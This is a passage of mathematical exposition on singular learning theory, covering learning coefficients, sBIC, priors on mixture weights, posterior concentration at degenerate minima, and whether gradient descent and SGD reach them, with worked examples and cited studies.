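1. For each model i and each model j contained in it (including i itself), take the maximum likelihood under model i and multiply it by (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, using the λ and m that hold when the truth is a typical member of model j.
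2. Average these numbers over j, weighting each by the marginal likelihood of model j.
3. Those marginal likelihoods are also unknown, so replace them by the averages from step 2. This gives a system of equations that one can solve from the smallest model upwards. Each step is a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution.

Under conditions that hold for models such as reduced-rank regression and factor analysis, sBIC selects the smallest true model with probability tending to 1 and differs from the log marginal likelihood by only a bounded amount.

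sBIC's advantage over BIC appears at moderate sample sizes. Drton and Plummer simulated reduced-rank regressions with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and true rank 5. With 300 observations, sBIC selected the right rank in the vast majority of 200 runs, while BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in almost all of them. On binomial mixtures with four true components, sBIC again needed less data than BIC, even with upper bounds on the learning coefficients instead of exact values. On a well-known set of galaxy data, where the variances were also unknown, BIC gave high scores to three, four and five components, and its scores dropped quickly beyond five. sBIC scored six components highest and five almost as high, which was closer to the result of a full Bayesian analysis.

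BIC loses its link to the marginal likelihood in singular models, but it can still be useful for selecting a model. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) proves, under explicit assumptions, that BIC still finds the smallest of the best-fitting factor models as the sample grows. Many other penalties also have this property.

### Priors that are zero or infinite at the edge

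All the values so far assume a prior density that is positive and finite at the minimum. In a mixture, the points with an empty component lie on the boundary of the parameter region, where many common priors have a density that is zero or infinite. Lin warns that boundaries can be critical in model selection because the parameter space of a simple model is often part of the boundary of a more complex one.

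The usual prior for mixture weights is the Dirichlet distribution. For two components with equal Dirichlet parameters, the density of the weight a is proportional to a^(α−1)(1 − a)^(α−1), where the user chooses α > 0. The density is uniform for α = 1. At a = 0 and a = 1, it is infinite for α < 1 and zero for α > 1. If the density were exactly αa^(α−1), the prior probability that a is below 0.01 would be 1% for α = 1, 10% for α = 1/2 and 63% for α = 0.1.

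We now measure prior mass instead of volume. Near an empty point K is equivalent to p² + a², and the prior mass with a below √ε is proportional to

∫ a^(α−1) da = ε^(α/2)/α,

with the integral running from 0 to √ε. The weight therefore contributes α/2 to λ instead of 1/2, and the empty points have **λ = (1 + α)/2**. Merged points with 0 < a < 1 keep λ = 3/4. At the corner the term a²b₁⁴ has ratios α/2 and 1/4, so λ is the smaller of (1 + α)/2 and 3/4.

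| α | λ at empty points | λ at the corner | λ at merged points, 0 < a < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

**The empty points are more degenerate than the merged ones when α is below 1/2, and less degenerate when α is above 1/2.** The model, the true distribution and W₀ are the same in every row. As α approaches 0, λ at the empty points approaches 1/2, the value for a model with only one Gaussian, so the spare component adds almost nothing to λ. When α = 3, λ at the empty points is 2. This is above 3/2, which is half the number of parameters and the upper limit on λ when the prior is positive.

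At α = 1/2 all three columns have the same value, but m is 2 at the corner and 1 at the other points. The low-loss prior mass near the corner is then spread evenly in log a, for a between about √ε and 1.

### When do superfluous components empty out?

Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved a theorem with the same threshold. They consider a mixture with more components than the truth, in which each component has D parameters of its own, and a prior on the weights that behaves like a product of powers p_j^(α_j − 1). The prior must otherwise be continuous and positive. The component densities must be smooth, and a condition on their first and second derivatives has to rule out cancellations up to second order. Then, as the number n of observations grows:

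- If every α_j is below D/2, the posterior empties the extra components. Their total weight falls below n^(−1/2+δ), for any δ > 0, with posterior probability tending to 1.
- If every α_j is above D/2, the extra components do not empty out at this rate. Two or more components tend to merge instead, each with a weight that is not negligible.

We can recover the threshold by counting. An empty spare component adds α/2 to λ. A merged one adds D/4, like a copied hidden unit with D inputs and a nonzero output weight. The first number is smaller exactly when α < D/2. For unit-variance Gaussians on the line D = 1, which gives the threshold of 1/2 found above. The proof also rests on this comparison. Rousseau and Mengersen bound the prior mass close to each kind of minimum, and for two components and one true one their exponents are (1 + α)/2 and 3/4. (How such exponents turn into posterior probabilities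 is the subject of the next section.)

With a uniform prior on the weights (α = 1), the outcome thus depends on D. Rousseau and Mengersen fitted two components to data from a single Gaussian, with up to 5,000 observations. When only the means were unknown, both means settled near 0 but the weights stayed unstable even in large samples, as expected if the components merge and the weight a is free. With two-dimensional Gaussians whose means and variances were all unknown, one component was effectively empty. The theorem does not cover the case where every α_j equals D/2, and Rousseau and Mengersen conjecture that the posterior then has no stable limit. The extra logarithm at α = 1/2 is consistent with this conjecture, because most of the low-loss prior mass has small a, but a does not shrink at a single rate.

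A prior rarely matters this much in large samples, and the best choice depends on the purpose. Rousseau and Mengersen recommend small α, because someone who fits a single mixture with more components than needed can then tell from the weights how many are real. For comparing mixtures of different sizes, Drton and Plummer instead suggest α of at least D/2. With α = 0.1 and D = 1, a superfluous component lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of only about n^0.05, or 1.4 for 1,000 observations, so the comparison hardly penalises it. Raising α to at least D/2 restores the factor of 5.6.

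The prior can also change λ at the merged points. *Repulsive Mixtures* (2012) develops priors that push components apart. Multiplying the prior for two unit-variance Gaussians by |b₁ − b₂|^ρ, with ρ > 0, leaves less prior mass at small gaps between the means. K still grows like the fourth power of the gap, but λ at the merged points with 0 < a < 1 rises from 3/4 to (3 + ρ)/4. With a uniform prior on the weights, the empty points still have λ = 1, so for ρ > 1 they are more degenerate than these merged points.

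## Which minima does the Bayesian posterior favour?

The posterior density is the prior density φ(w) times the likelihood of n observations, normalised to integrate to 1. It is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w), where Lₙ is the average negative log-likelihood. If we ignore the randomness of the data for now and replace Lₙ by its expected value, which equals K plus a constant, each parameter has weight exp(−nK(w))φ(w). With a flat prior, the posterior density is the same at every point of W₀, so the posterior can favour one minimum over another only because of the volume of nearby parameters with small K.

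### From volume to posterior mass

Since exp(−nK) is the integral of n·e^(−nε) over all ε above K, we can add up the weights in a small ball B around w* through the volume V(ε):

∫_B exp(−nK) dw = n ∫ e^(−nε) V(ε) dε,

with the second integral running from 0 to infinity. Setting ε = t/n and inserting the volume law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) gives

**mass near w* ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),**

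where Γ(λ + 1) is the integral of t^λ e^(−t). For K = w², c is 2 and the formula gives √(π/n), the familiar Gaussian integral. A smooth positive prior multiplies the mass by roughly φ(w*).

The ratio of posterior mass between two neighbourhoods therefore grows like a power of n if their λ differ. In the tanh network with one spare unit, λ is 5/4 where the spare unit copies the true one and 3/2 where it has zero output weight and its own input weight. The ratio of the first neighbourhood's mass to the second's is n^(1/4) times a constant. Ignoring the constant, the ratio is 10 at n = 10⁴ and 100 at n = 10⁸. If only m differs, the ratio grows much more slowly, like a power of log n.

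### How slowly the crossing wins

The product loss K = w₁²w₂² shows how slow this is. With a flat prior on [−1, 1]², the square where |w₁| and |w₂| are both below 0.1 covers 1% of the area. What share of the posterior does it contain?

Let u = |w₁w₂|. By the earlier area formula for this loss, the part of the large square with product at most u has area 4u(1 − log u), whose derivative is −4 log u. The total weight is therefore

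4 ∫ (−log u) exp(−nu²) du ≈ √(π/n) (log n + 1.96),

with u running from 0 to 1. The number 1.96 is Euler's constant plus 2 log 2. For the small square, write each weight as 0.1 times a new variable. This replaces n by n/10⁴ and multiplies the area by 0.01, and the two changes cancel in the factor in front. The share is

(log n − 9.21 + 1.96) / (log n + 1.96).

The origin's share of the posterior mass is 42% at n = 10⁶ and 69% at n = 10¹². The share tends to 100% as n grows, but it takes about 10³⁹ observations to reach 90%. The last column of the table gives the share for the three-line loss (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))², where λ itself drops from 1/2 to 1/3 at the origin.

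| n | Product loss, both weights below 0.1 | Product loss, both below 0.01 | Three lines, both below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 42% | 1.4% | 28% |
| 10¹² | 69% | 38% | 93% |
| 10³⁹ | 90% | 80% | over 99.99% |

For the three lines, the share of posterior mass outside the small square falls like n^(−1/6), since the two values of λ differ by 1/6. Even so, at a million observations the posterior for this loss has less of its mass near the origin than the posterior for the product loss does. The three-line loss is so flat near the origin that weights of size 0.1 are still hard to tell from zero.

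### What the limit looks like

Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, studied the limit of such distributions, which physicists call Gibbs measures with inverse temperature n, for general energy functions. If the minima form smooth compact surfaces and the energy is regular enough, the limit is concentrated on the surfaces of highest dimension. Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, give its density there as the prior divided by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian in the directions normal to the surface. They assume that the surfaces don't meet and that the Hessian is positive definite in those directions. Every minimum is then a Morse–Bott point and λ is half the codimension, so the surfaces of highest dimension are those with the smallest λ.

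Posterior density can vary along a stratum even when λ and m are constant. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, in a bounded region with a flat prior, λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere, so the exponents don't distinguish between points. The density per unit length at (a, 1/a) is proportional to 1/√(a² + 1/a²), and multiplying by the length element gives a mass proportional to da/a. The stretch from a = 1 to a = 2 therefore has as much mass as the stretch from a = 2 to a = 4, which is almost twice as long.

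The same recipe fails for the product loss because the density along the axis w₂ = 0 would be 1/|w₁|, and its integral down to w₁ = 0 is infinite. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2021), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, exclude this case by requiring a generalized Jacobian to be nonzero at every minimum. For the product loss that Jacobian is √(w₁² + w₂²), which vanishes only at the crossing. The integral diverges only logarithmically, which is why all the mass concentrates at the origin, but slowly. Under the assumptions of Hasenpflug and colleagues, the average distance that mass has to move to reach its limiting position shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). For the product loss it is about 4/(log n + 2), or 0.25 at n = 10⁶ and 0.14 at n = 10¹².

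The posterior does not concentrate at a point where its density is infinite if the density has a finite integral. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, all the posterior mass goes to the axis w₂ = 0, where λ = 1/4, rather than the other axis, where λ = 1/2. The density along w₂ = 0 is proportional to |w₁|^(−1/2), which is infinite at the origin. The part with |w₁| below 0.1 holds √0.1, or 32%, of the mass, and this share doesn't grow with n. The origin has the same λ and m as the rest of the axis, so the posterior stays spread along all of it.

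Once the quadratic assumptions fail, the dimension of a set of minima no longer reliably predicts its share of the posterior mass. The tanh network with one spare unit has twelve lines of minima, but in the limit all the mass lies on the four lines of duplicated units. Ievlev (2026), in *Laplace Asymptotics near Stratified Minimum Sets*, gives an example in which an isolated point contributes at the same order as a curve. A robot arm with three joints has to place its hand at a given spot in the plane, and the posterior is over its joint angles. The exact solutions include a smooth curve of configurations and one isolated configuration with a joint at its limit. As the target becomes more precise, the limiting posterior spreads part of its mass along the curve and puts the rest on the isolated configuration.

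### Internal model selection

We can use the free energy to compare regions of a single model's parameter space as well as whole models. If Fₙ(U) is the local free energy of a region U, the posterior probability of U is proportional to exp(−Fₙ(U)), so the region with the lowest local free energy is the most probable. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls this *internal model selection* and traces it to Watanabe's 2009 book.

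For two regions A and B whose best parameters have average losses L_A and L_B, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the comparison as

log [P(A)/P(B)] = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + smaller terms.

If the losses are equal, the first term cancels and the posterior favours the region with the lower λ. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) shows that the total free energy of K regions differs from the smallest local free energy by at most log K, which justifies treating the total as a minimum over regions.

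A good approximation to the free energy can still approximate the posterior poorly. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the contributions of all other regions as exponentially suppressed. The suppression is exponential in the free-energy gap, but between minima of equal loss that gap grows no faster than log n. The other regions' contributions therefore shrink only as a power of n, or as a power of log n if the minima differ only in m. For the product loss, 58% of the posterior mass is still outside the small square at a million observations.

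All of this concerns the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that it is an open question whether the posterior also predicts which minima gradient descent selects.

### What data noise adds

Real data make Lₙ differ from its expected value. Watanabe writes the effect as

nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · Aₙ(w),

where Kₙ is the average of log [q(x)/p(x|w)] over the observed data and Aₙ is a random function with mean zero. On W₀ itself the noise does nothing, because all those parameters give the same distribution and so fit any dataset equally well. Most of the mass near W₀ has nK of order 1, and there the random term is also of order 1. Watanabe uses a resolution of singularities to show that Aₙ has a well-behaved Gaussian limit even as K goes to zero. So noise multiplies the mass of a neighbourhood by a random factor that neither grows nor shrinks systematically with n, and any ratio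 that grows with n eventually outruns it.

For a normal model with unknown mean w and true mean 0, the factor is exp(Z²/2), where Z is the sample mean divided by its standard error. Its median is about 1.3, and it exceeds 6.8 in one dataset out of twenty. If two neighbourhoods have the same λ and m but their weights change the function in different ways, their factors differ. The dataset can then determine which neighbourhood gets more posterior mass, however large n is.

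For the product loss, we can calculate how noise in the data changes the shares. Suppose y = w₂w₁x plus noise of variance ½, the inputs have mean square 1, and the true function is zero, so that K is exactly w₁²w₂². If the least-squares slope in the data is zero, the noiseless calculation applies unchanged. If the slope is two standard errors from zero, the small square's share falls from 42% to 32% at n = 10⁶, and from 69% to 66% at n = 10¹². The share falls because a nonzero slope favours products w₁w₂ slightly away from zero, which are harder to reach when both weights are small.

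Noise matters much more when no parameter matches the truth exactly, because two parameters can then have the same expected loss but give different distributions. Watanabe's review excludes this case by assumption. Suppose a model allows only the means 1 and −1, and the data have mean 0 and variance 1. The log of the likelihood ratio is twice the sum of the observations, which is typically of size 2√n. At n = 10⁴ that is 200, while a difference of 1/4 in λ contributes 2.3. Differences in λ can therefore determine which parameters the posterior favours only when those parameters give the same distribution, as they do on W₀.

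### When a less degenerate minimum holds more mass

The posterior is commonly said to concentrate on the most degenerate points, but the constant c Γ(λ + 1) can delay this until the sample size is very large, especially with many parameters.

Take a model with 100 parameters and two separate minima, both with zero loss. Near the first, K is the sum of the squares of all 100 coordinates, so λ = 50. Near the second, K is 1.1 times the sum of 99 squares plus the fourth power of the last coordinate, so λ = 49.5 + 0.25 = 49.75. The second minimum is more degenerate, but its other directions are 10% more sharply curved. With equal prior density, the ratio of the first mass to the second is

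1.1^49.5 × 0.98 × n^(−1/4) ≈ 109 n^(−1/4),

where 0.98 comes from comparing the quadratic integral with the quartic one. The less degenerate minimum is ahead by 11 to 1 at n = 10⁴ and by 3.5 to 1 at a million. The two draw level at about 140 million observations. A 10% difference in curvature is negligible in one direction, but over 99 directions it multiplies the mass by 112.

Differences in curvature are less likely to outweigh large gaps in λ. In the two-layer linear network with 100 × 100 matrices and a zero target, λ runs from 3750 to 5000. At n = 10⁴, this gap would favour the minima with the lowest λ by a factor of 10^5000, while a 10% difference in curvature over 10,000 directions would contribute a factor of about 10^207. But with 20,000 parameters and 10⁴ observations, it is doubtful that the asymptotic law already applies.

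Researchers often leave the constants out. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) assumes that the lower-order terms of the two regions cancel. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which compares different programs that solve the same task, instead predicts that some of these terms matter. The constant also includes the prior density at the minimum, unless that density is zero or infinite and changes λ itself, as with empty mixture components.

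### Why loss beats degeneracy in the end

In the log posterior odds between two minima, the difference in loss is multiplied by n, while the difference in λ is multiplied only by log n. Suppose minimum A's λ is 1/4 lower than minimum B's, but its loss is 0.0001 higher. Ignoring constants, the odds in favour of A are n^(1/4) e^(−0.0001n).

- At n = 10,000 they are 3.7 to 1.
- At about 25,000 they are even.
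- At n = 100,000 they are more than 1,000 to 1 against A.

A larger gap in λ only postpones the change. If λ differed by 100, the change would come at about 17 million observations. So the most degenerate minimum can dominate in the limit only if its loss is exactly the lowest possible. At finite n, a parameter outside W₀ can hold more mass than any parameter inside it. As n grows, the posterior then jumps from one region to another, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* points out that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong.

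Chen and colleagues tested such a jump on a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Each input has a two-dimensional weight vector, and at the relevant critical points the longest vectors form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves one input out, has λ = 7 and loss 0.06874. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 and loss 0.04819. Its weights are larger, so under a standard normal prior its density is about 16 times lower, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. The two regions should be equally probable when

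0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

or at n = 601. Without the prior term the answer would be about 445.

Chen and colleagues then drew posterior samples with a Monte Carlo method for ten datasets at each sample size and sorted the samples by the polygon's number of corners. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 observations. This supports the formula at moderate n, with some reservations. They included only the prior's contribution to the constant and left out the curvature. Below about 400 observations, many samples lay far from any known critical point, so their classification became unreliable. The match also depends on a factor of two in the loss. Under the unit-variance noise model they state, the loss is half the squared error, which would move the predicted crossover to about 1,300 observations.

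## Does gradient training end at the most degenerate minima?

The posterior covers all of parameter space at once, but gradient training follows a single path, so its endpoint depends on its starting point. Gradient flow is the idealised version of training, with infinitely small steps along the exact gradient of the loss. On the product loss K = (w₁w₂)² it obeys

dw₁/dt = −2w₁w₂² and dw₂/dt = −2w₁²w₂.

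Both w₁² and w₂² therefore fall at the rate 4w₁²w₂², and their difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant. A run from (1, 0.5) has a difference of 0.75, so it ends at (√0.75, 0), or about (0.87, 0). Only runs with |w₁| = |w₂| reach the origin. Their loss falls like 1/(16t²), while other runs converge exponentially.

If the starting points are spread evenly over the square [−1, 1]², about 3.5% of training runs end within 0.1 of the origin, however long they last. By contrast, the share of the posterior near the origin keeps growing with more data.

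### Which strata can a linear network reach?

For a two-layer linear network y = BAx, gradient flow keeps a whole matrix constant:

D = BᵀB − AAᵀ,

with one row and one column per hidden unit. When the target is zero, D determines which stratum the run reaches. At the end BA = 0, so the product of BᵀB and AAᵀ is zero. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so they act on perpendicular directions, and BᵀB is the positive part of D while −AAᵀ is the negative part. The final rank of B is therefore the number of positive eigenvalues of D at the start, and the final rank of A is the number of negative ones.

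With three-by-three matrices, a random start almost surely gives D three nonzero eigenvalues. The final ranks of A and B then add up to 3, so m = 1 and λ is 7/2 or 9/2. Training from such a start therefore cannot reach the most degenerate minima, which have λ = 7/2 and m = 2. If every singular value of B starts larger than every singular value of A, training ends with A = 0 and B invertible, where λ = 9/2, the largest value for this loss.

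If a run starts *balanced*, with D = 0, and converges to zero loss, then BᵀB = AAᵀ at the end. This forces A and B to have the same rank as the target, which makes the factorization one of the most degenerate. Small initial weights make D small, so the run ends near such a factorization but usually not at one. Even a balanced run gets there only in the limit. According to *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021), the product of the layers keeps its rank at every finite time, though the rank may drop in the limit.

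D does not determine the whole endpoint. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) count four independent ways to change the basis of the hidden units for 2 × 2 factors, but only three conserved quantities, the three distinct entries of D. Rotating the hidden units adds no fourth conserved quantity. With a zero target, D fixes the singular values of both factors but not their orientation relative to the inputs and outputs.

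### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size η, the learning rate. On the product loss, each step multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4η²K, so the imbalance shrinks only while the loss K is positive. For the run from (1, 0.5) with η = 0.01, the imbalance falls by about 0.25% in total.

Large steps have more effect. At an axis point (c, 0) the curvature across the axis is 2c², so if c² > 1/η, steps overshoot by growing amounts and a run cannot settle there. If the run does not diverge, it oscillates across the axis, which keeps the loss positive and shrinks the imbalance until the run reaches a flatter part. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses this for a two-factor model with a nonzero target. Once the steps are small enough for the run to settle, the imbalance stops changing, unless the labels are noisy.

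### Label noise on the product loss

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a few examples instead of the full expected loss. Suppose each label is pure noise ε with variance σ², and the inputs x have mean square 1. A step on one example replaces w₁ by w₁ + gw₂ and w₂ by w₂ + gw₁, where g = 2ηx(ε − w₁w₂x). This multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 + g and w₁ − w₂ by 1 − g. The imbalance is their product, so

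**w₁² − w₂² is multiplied by 1 − g² at every step.**

The sign of the noise does not matter. Near the minima the average of g² is 4η²σ², so with η = 0.01 and σ = 1 the imbalance falls by about 0.04% per step. The square root of the imbalance, which is the distance from the origin at which a noiseless run would end, halves about every 3,500 steps. The loss also keeps w₁w₂ close to zero, so the weights move toward the origin.

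This is a case of a general result from Blanc and colleagues, who proved in 2020 that label noise moves SGD along a set of minima toward a smaller *Hessian trace*, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For the product loss, the trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest at the origin. Near (a, 0), noise keeps w₂ slightly away from zero, and the gradient then pushes w₁ toward zero, because the low-loss strip is wider closer to the origin.

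Blanc and colleagues analyzed about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the trace changes only slightly. Li, Wang and Arora extended the analysis to η^(−2) steps in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), long enough for the run to travel a fixed distance along the minima. In the limit of small η, the run follows the negative gradient of the trace along the minima. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for certain two-layer networks, the run comes close to the smallest trace on the zero-loss set.

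Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank, so it covers the drift along an axis but not the arrival at the origin, where the rank drops to 0.

### Noise of equal size in every direction

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, drops the smoothness assumption but changes the noise. Langevin dynamics adds random noise of equal strength in all directions to gradient flow. Larsson asks how a run moves along the zero-loss set as the pull of the loss becomes very strong.

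- On the product loss, a run on an axis feels an inward drift of 1/|w₁|, reaches the origin in finite time and stays there.
- On w₁²w₂⁴, a run on the axis w₁ = 0, where λ = 1/2, reaches the origin and crosses to the axis w₂ = 0, where λ = 1/4. It then wanders along that axis forever and can pass through the origin, which has the same λ and m.

This matches the posterior on both losses. For general analytic losses, Larsson divides the minima into strata by λ and m and derives a candidate motion on each stratum. A run can leave a stratum only for a more degenerate one, unless it leaves the region under study. Larsson does not prove that the noisy process converges to this motion, or that the pieces on different strata join into one process. The method does not yet extend to the noise of ordinary SGD, whose strength depends on direction and position.

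### Hessian trace and λ are different quantities

On the product loss, the trace is smallest exactly where m rises to 2, so label noise leads to the most degenerate minimum. In general, the minimum with the smallest trace need not be the most degenerate, because the trace can change along a stratum.

On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, for example, λ and m are constant, but the trace is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained this model on noisy labels with η = 0.01 and one example per step. Each run quickly reached the hyperbola and then drifted along it to one of these two points.

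They also trained two 16 × 16 layers whose product should be the identity. All exact solutions are Morse–Bott points with λ = 128, but SGD consistently settled on particular ones. With equal noise in every output, the layers came out nearly orthogonal, which also minimises the trace. With unequal noise, the first layer's singular values were close to the fourth roots of the noise variances, so an output with 16 times the variance had a singular value twice as large. These solutions do not minimise the trace, so the noise can matter as much as the shape of the loss. Arditi and colleagues predict which solutions SGD reaches by finding the exact solutions with the smallest average squared minibatch gradient. They do not prove that SGD converges to these solutions, and the prediction was less accurate in some experiments with correlated inputs and noise.

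In another experiment, each layer was the identity plus a product of two matrices, I + PQ. All the factors went to zero during training without any explicit penalty on their size. This point is no more degenerate than the minima around it. In one dimension, a change of coordinates turns the loss into (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)². Blowing up the origin gives a ratio of 4/4 = 1, while the rest of the zero-loss set has ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every minimum. With 16 × 16 layers, the formula for reduced-rank regression gives λ = 128 and m = 1 at every minimum, provided the factors are wide enough to express every matrix.

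**Label noise can even move a run away from more degenerate minima.** This happens in the earlier tanh network with one spare unit when the true function is tanh(x) and x is uniform between −1 and 1. On the line a₂ = 0, λ is 5/4 at b₂ = ±1, where the spare unit copies the true one, and 3/2 elsewhere, with m rising to 2 at b₂ = 0. The trace is a constant plus twice the average of tanh²(b₂x), which grows with |b₂|. A run that starts between b₂ = −1 and b₂ = 1 therefore drifts to b₂ = 0, away from the nearer of the two more degenerate minima.

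Two copies that share the output weight equally have a lower λ than the point a₂ = b₂ = 0, but a higher trace (1.08 versus 0.73). On Larsson's account, a run on the same line under Langevin noise could reach either b₂ = 0 or a copy. A run that reached b₂ = 0 would be stuck at an isolated point, although more degenerate minima exist elsewhere on the same connected set.

*Math for AI safety* points out that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to one Bayesian update rule. In the tanh example, the posterior eventually concentrates on the copies, but label noise can lead SGD away from them, so such a derivation does not settle which minimum SGD reaches.

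### Collapse to smaller networks

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave once inside. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation is zero at zero, the gradient for those weights is zero on every example. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they always receive identical updates. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

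Gradient noise can also attract runs to these sets from outside, because the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance. Raising a distance by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves it 1% shorter, and many such changes drive it to zero. For a single unit w₂σ(w₁x), where σ is now the activation function, they show that the origin attracts nearby runs if

σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²,

where ζ is the strength of the label noise. The right-hand side measures how much signal the data contain. When it is zero, as for the product loss with noiseless data, any label noise is enough. When it is positive, the origin is not a minimum at all, but strong noise still attracts runs to it. The collapse can therefore raise the training loss, which a preference among equally good minima never does.

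They then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and found large groups of units with nearly identical weights, counting two units as identical if their distance was within 10% of their norms. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, while the effect of batch size was more complicated. Test accuracy and training loss levelled off after 10⁴ steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but staying at that rate for longer before dropping to 0.01 still gave fewer distinct units and better final accuracy. These experiments did not measure λ, but the smaller networks correspond to the elimination and overlap singularities described earlier.

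### Moves between different solutions

Most evidence linking λ to training comes from runs that change the function a network computes, rather than runs that move within one zero-loss set. Chen and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior in the toy model of superposition. They trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, at a learning rate of 0.005, for 4,500 passes through the data. The runs started near a square, and the loss fell in steps between plateaus that matched known critical points. The estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped, so training moved toward less degenerate parameters as the fit improved.

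At 1,000 observations the posterior already favours the hexagon over the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some runs went from the pentagon to a variant with a positive bias for the sixth input, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a 28% higher loss. A high barrier or a long distance between two regions can stop SGD from moving between them without affecting their posterior masses. Chen and colleagues therefore propose only the weaker hypothesis that every transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior, and not the reverse. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

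Cullen and colleagues apply the same ideas to *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy saturated almost at once. The estimated λ of the training loss rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed. They interpret this as a move from a memorising solution to a more degenerate one that generalises. Both solutions fit the training data, but only the generalising one has zero population loss.

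Their exact formulas do not establish this order. For these sizes, they give λ values between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorisation with frozen input weights, and a generic value of 80,896 for a trained solution that uses all 1,024 units. The second value falls below 27,100 only if the solution effectively uses fewer than about 344 distinct units. The two formulas also describe different models, since the first holds half the network fixed. The case for a falling λ therefore rests on the sampled estimates.

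In the same runs, the estimates of the Hessian trace and λ rose and fell together until the network generalised. Afterwards the estimated λ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise, although accuracy no longer changed. This late phase is the closest these experiments come to showing movement among equivalent solutions. The training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so gradient noise may not be the cause of these late changes.

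## Can two networks that compute the same function have different coefficients?

Yes, because λ is defined at each parameter setting, and different settings can compute the same function. In the tanh network with one spare unit, λ is 5/4 where the spare unit copies the true one, and 3/2 where it has zero output weight and its own nonzero input weight.

A function has a single global coefficient, which is the smallest λ over all the parameters that compute it. For models that predict how people answer test questions, *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) derives λ at every parameter that matches the true response probabilities, and a global coefficient that depends only on those probabilities.

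A function's coefficient still depends on the network used to represent it. When the true function is a single tanh unit, the coefficient rises from 1 in a network with one hidden unit to 5/3 in a network with four. It can also depend on which inputs occur, because K is computed only from those inputs.

### Which moves change λ?

Every symmetry of the network preserves λ and m, whether it swaps hidden units, flips the signs of a tanh unit's weights, rescales a ReLU unit or changes the basis between two linear layers. Other moves along W₀ also preserve the function but can change λ or m. These include turning a spare unit with zero output weight into a copy of another unit, lowering the rank of a layer or a partial product in a linear network, and switching off the unit in Graziani's power network through its input weight instead of its output weight.

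Some parameter changes do not affect λ even though they are not symmetries, such as most changes to the input weight of a spare tanh unit whose output weight is zero. The resulting networks can still learn differently. *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026) considers new features that enter a network with zero output weights. The network computes the same function whichever features are added, but the gradient for the new output weights depends on the features' values. If the network fits every example exactly, this gradient is zero whichever features were added, so the difference appears only when the data change.

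### Turing machines as points of a loss landscape

"Implementation" is easier to define for a computer program than for a neural network. Murfet and Troiani's *Programs as Singularities* therefore studies λ for Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. For each combination of symbol and state, a table lists the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, right or not at all.

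Such tables are discrete, so they have no volume around them. Murfet and Troiani embed them in a continuous space in three steps:

1. Replace each entry of the table by a probability distribution over its possible values. An ordinary machine is then a corner of the parameter space, where every distribution is certain.
2. Let a fixed universal machine, which can simulate other machines from their tables, run this noisy table for a set number of steps. It draws a fresh sample each time it uses an entry.
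3. Take as the loss the average over inputs of the squared probability that the final state is wrong. This loss is equivalent to K if the labels and the predictions both include a small fixed chance of error.

Every machine that gives the right output on all the inputs is then a point of W₀ and has its own λ.

The Taylor coefficients of the loss at such a machine count the combinations of misreadings that change its output. The Hessian depends only on single misreadings. Each one has a vector that lists, for every input, the number of ways the misreading can change the output. The rank of the Hessian is the number of linearly independent vectors among these.

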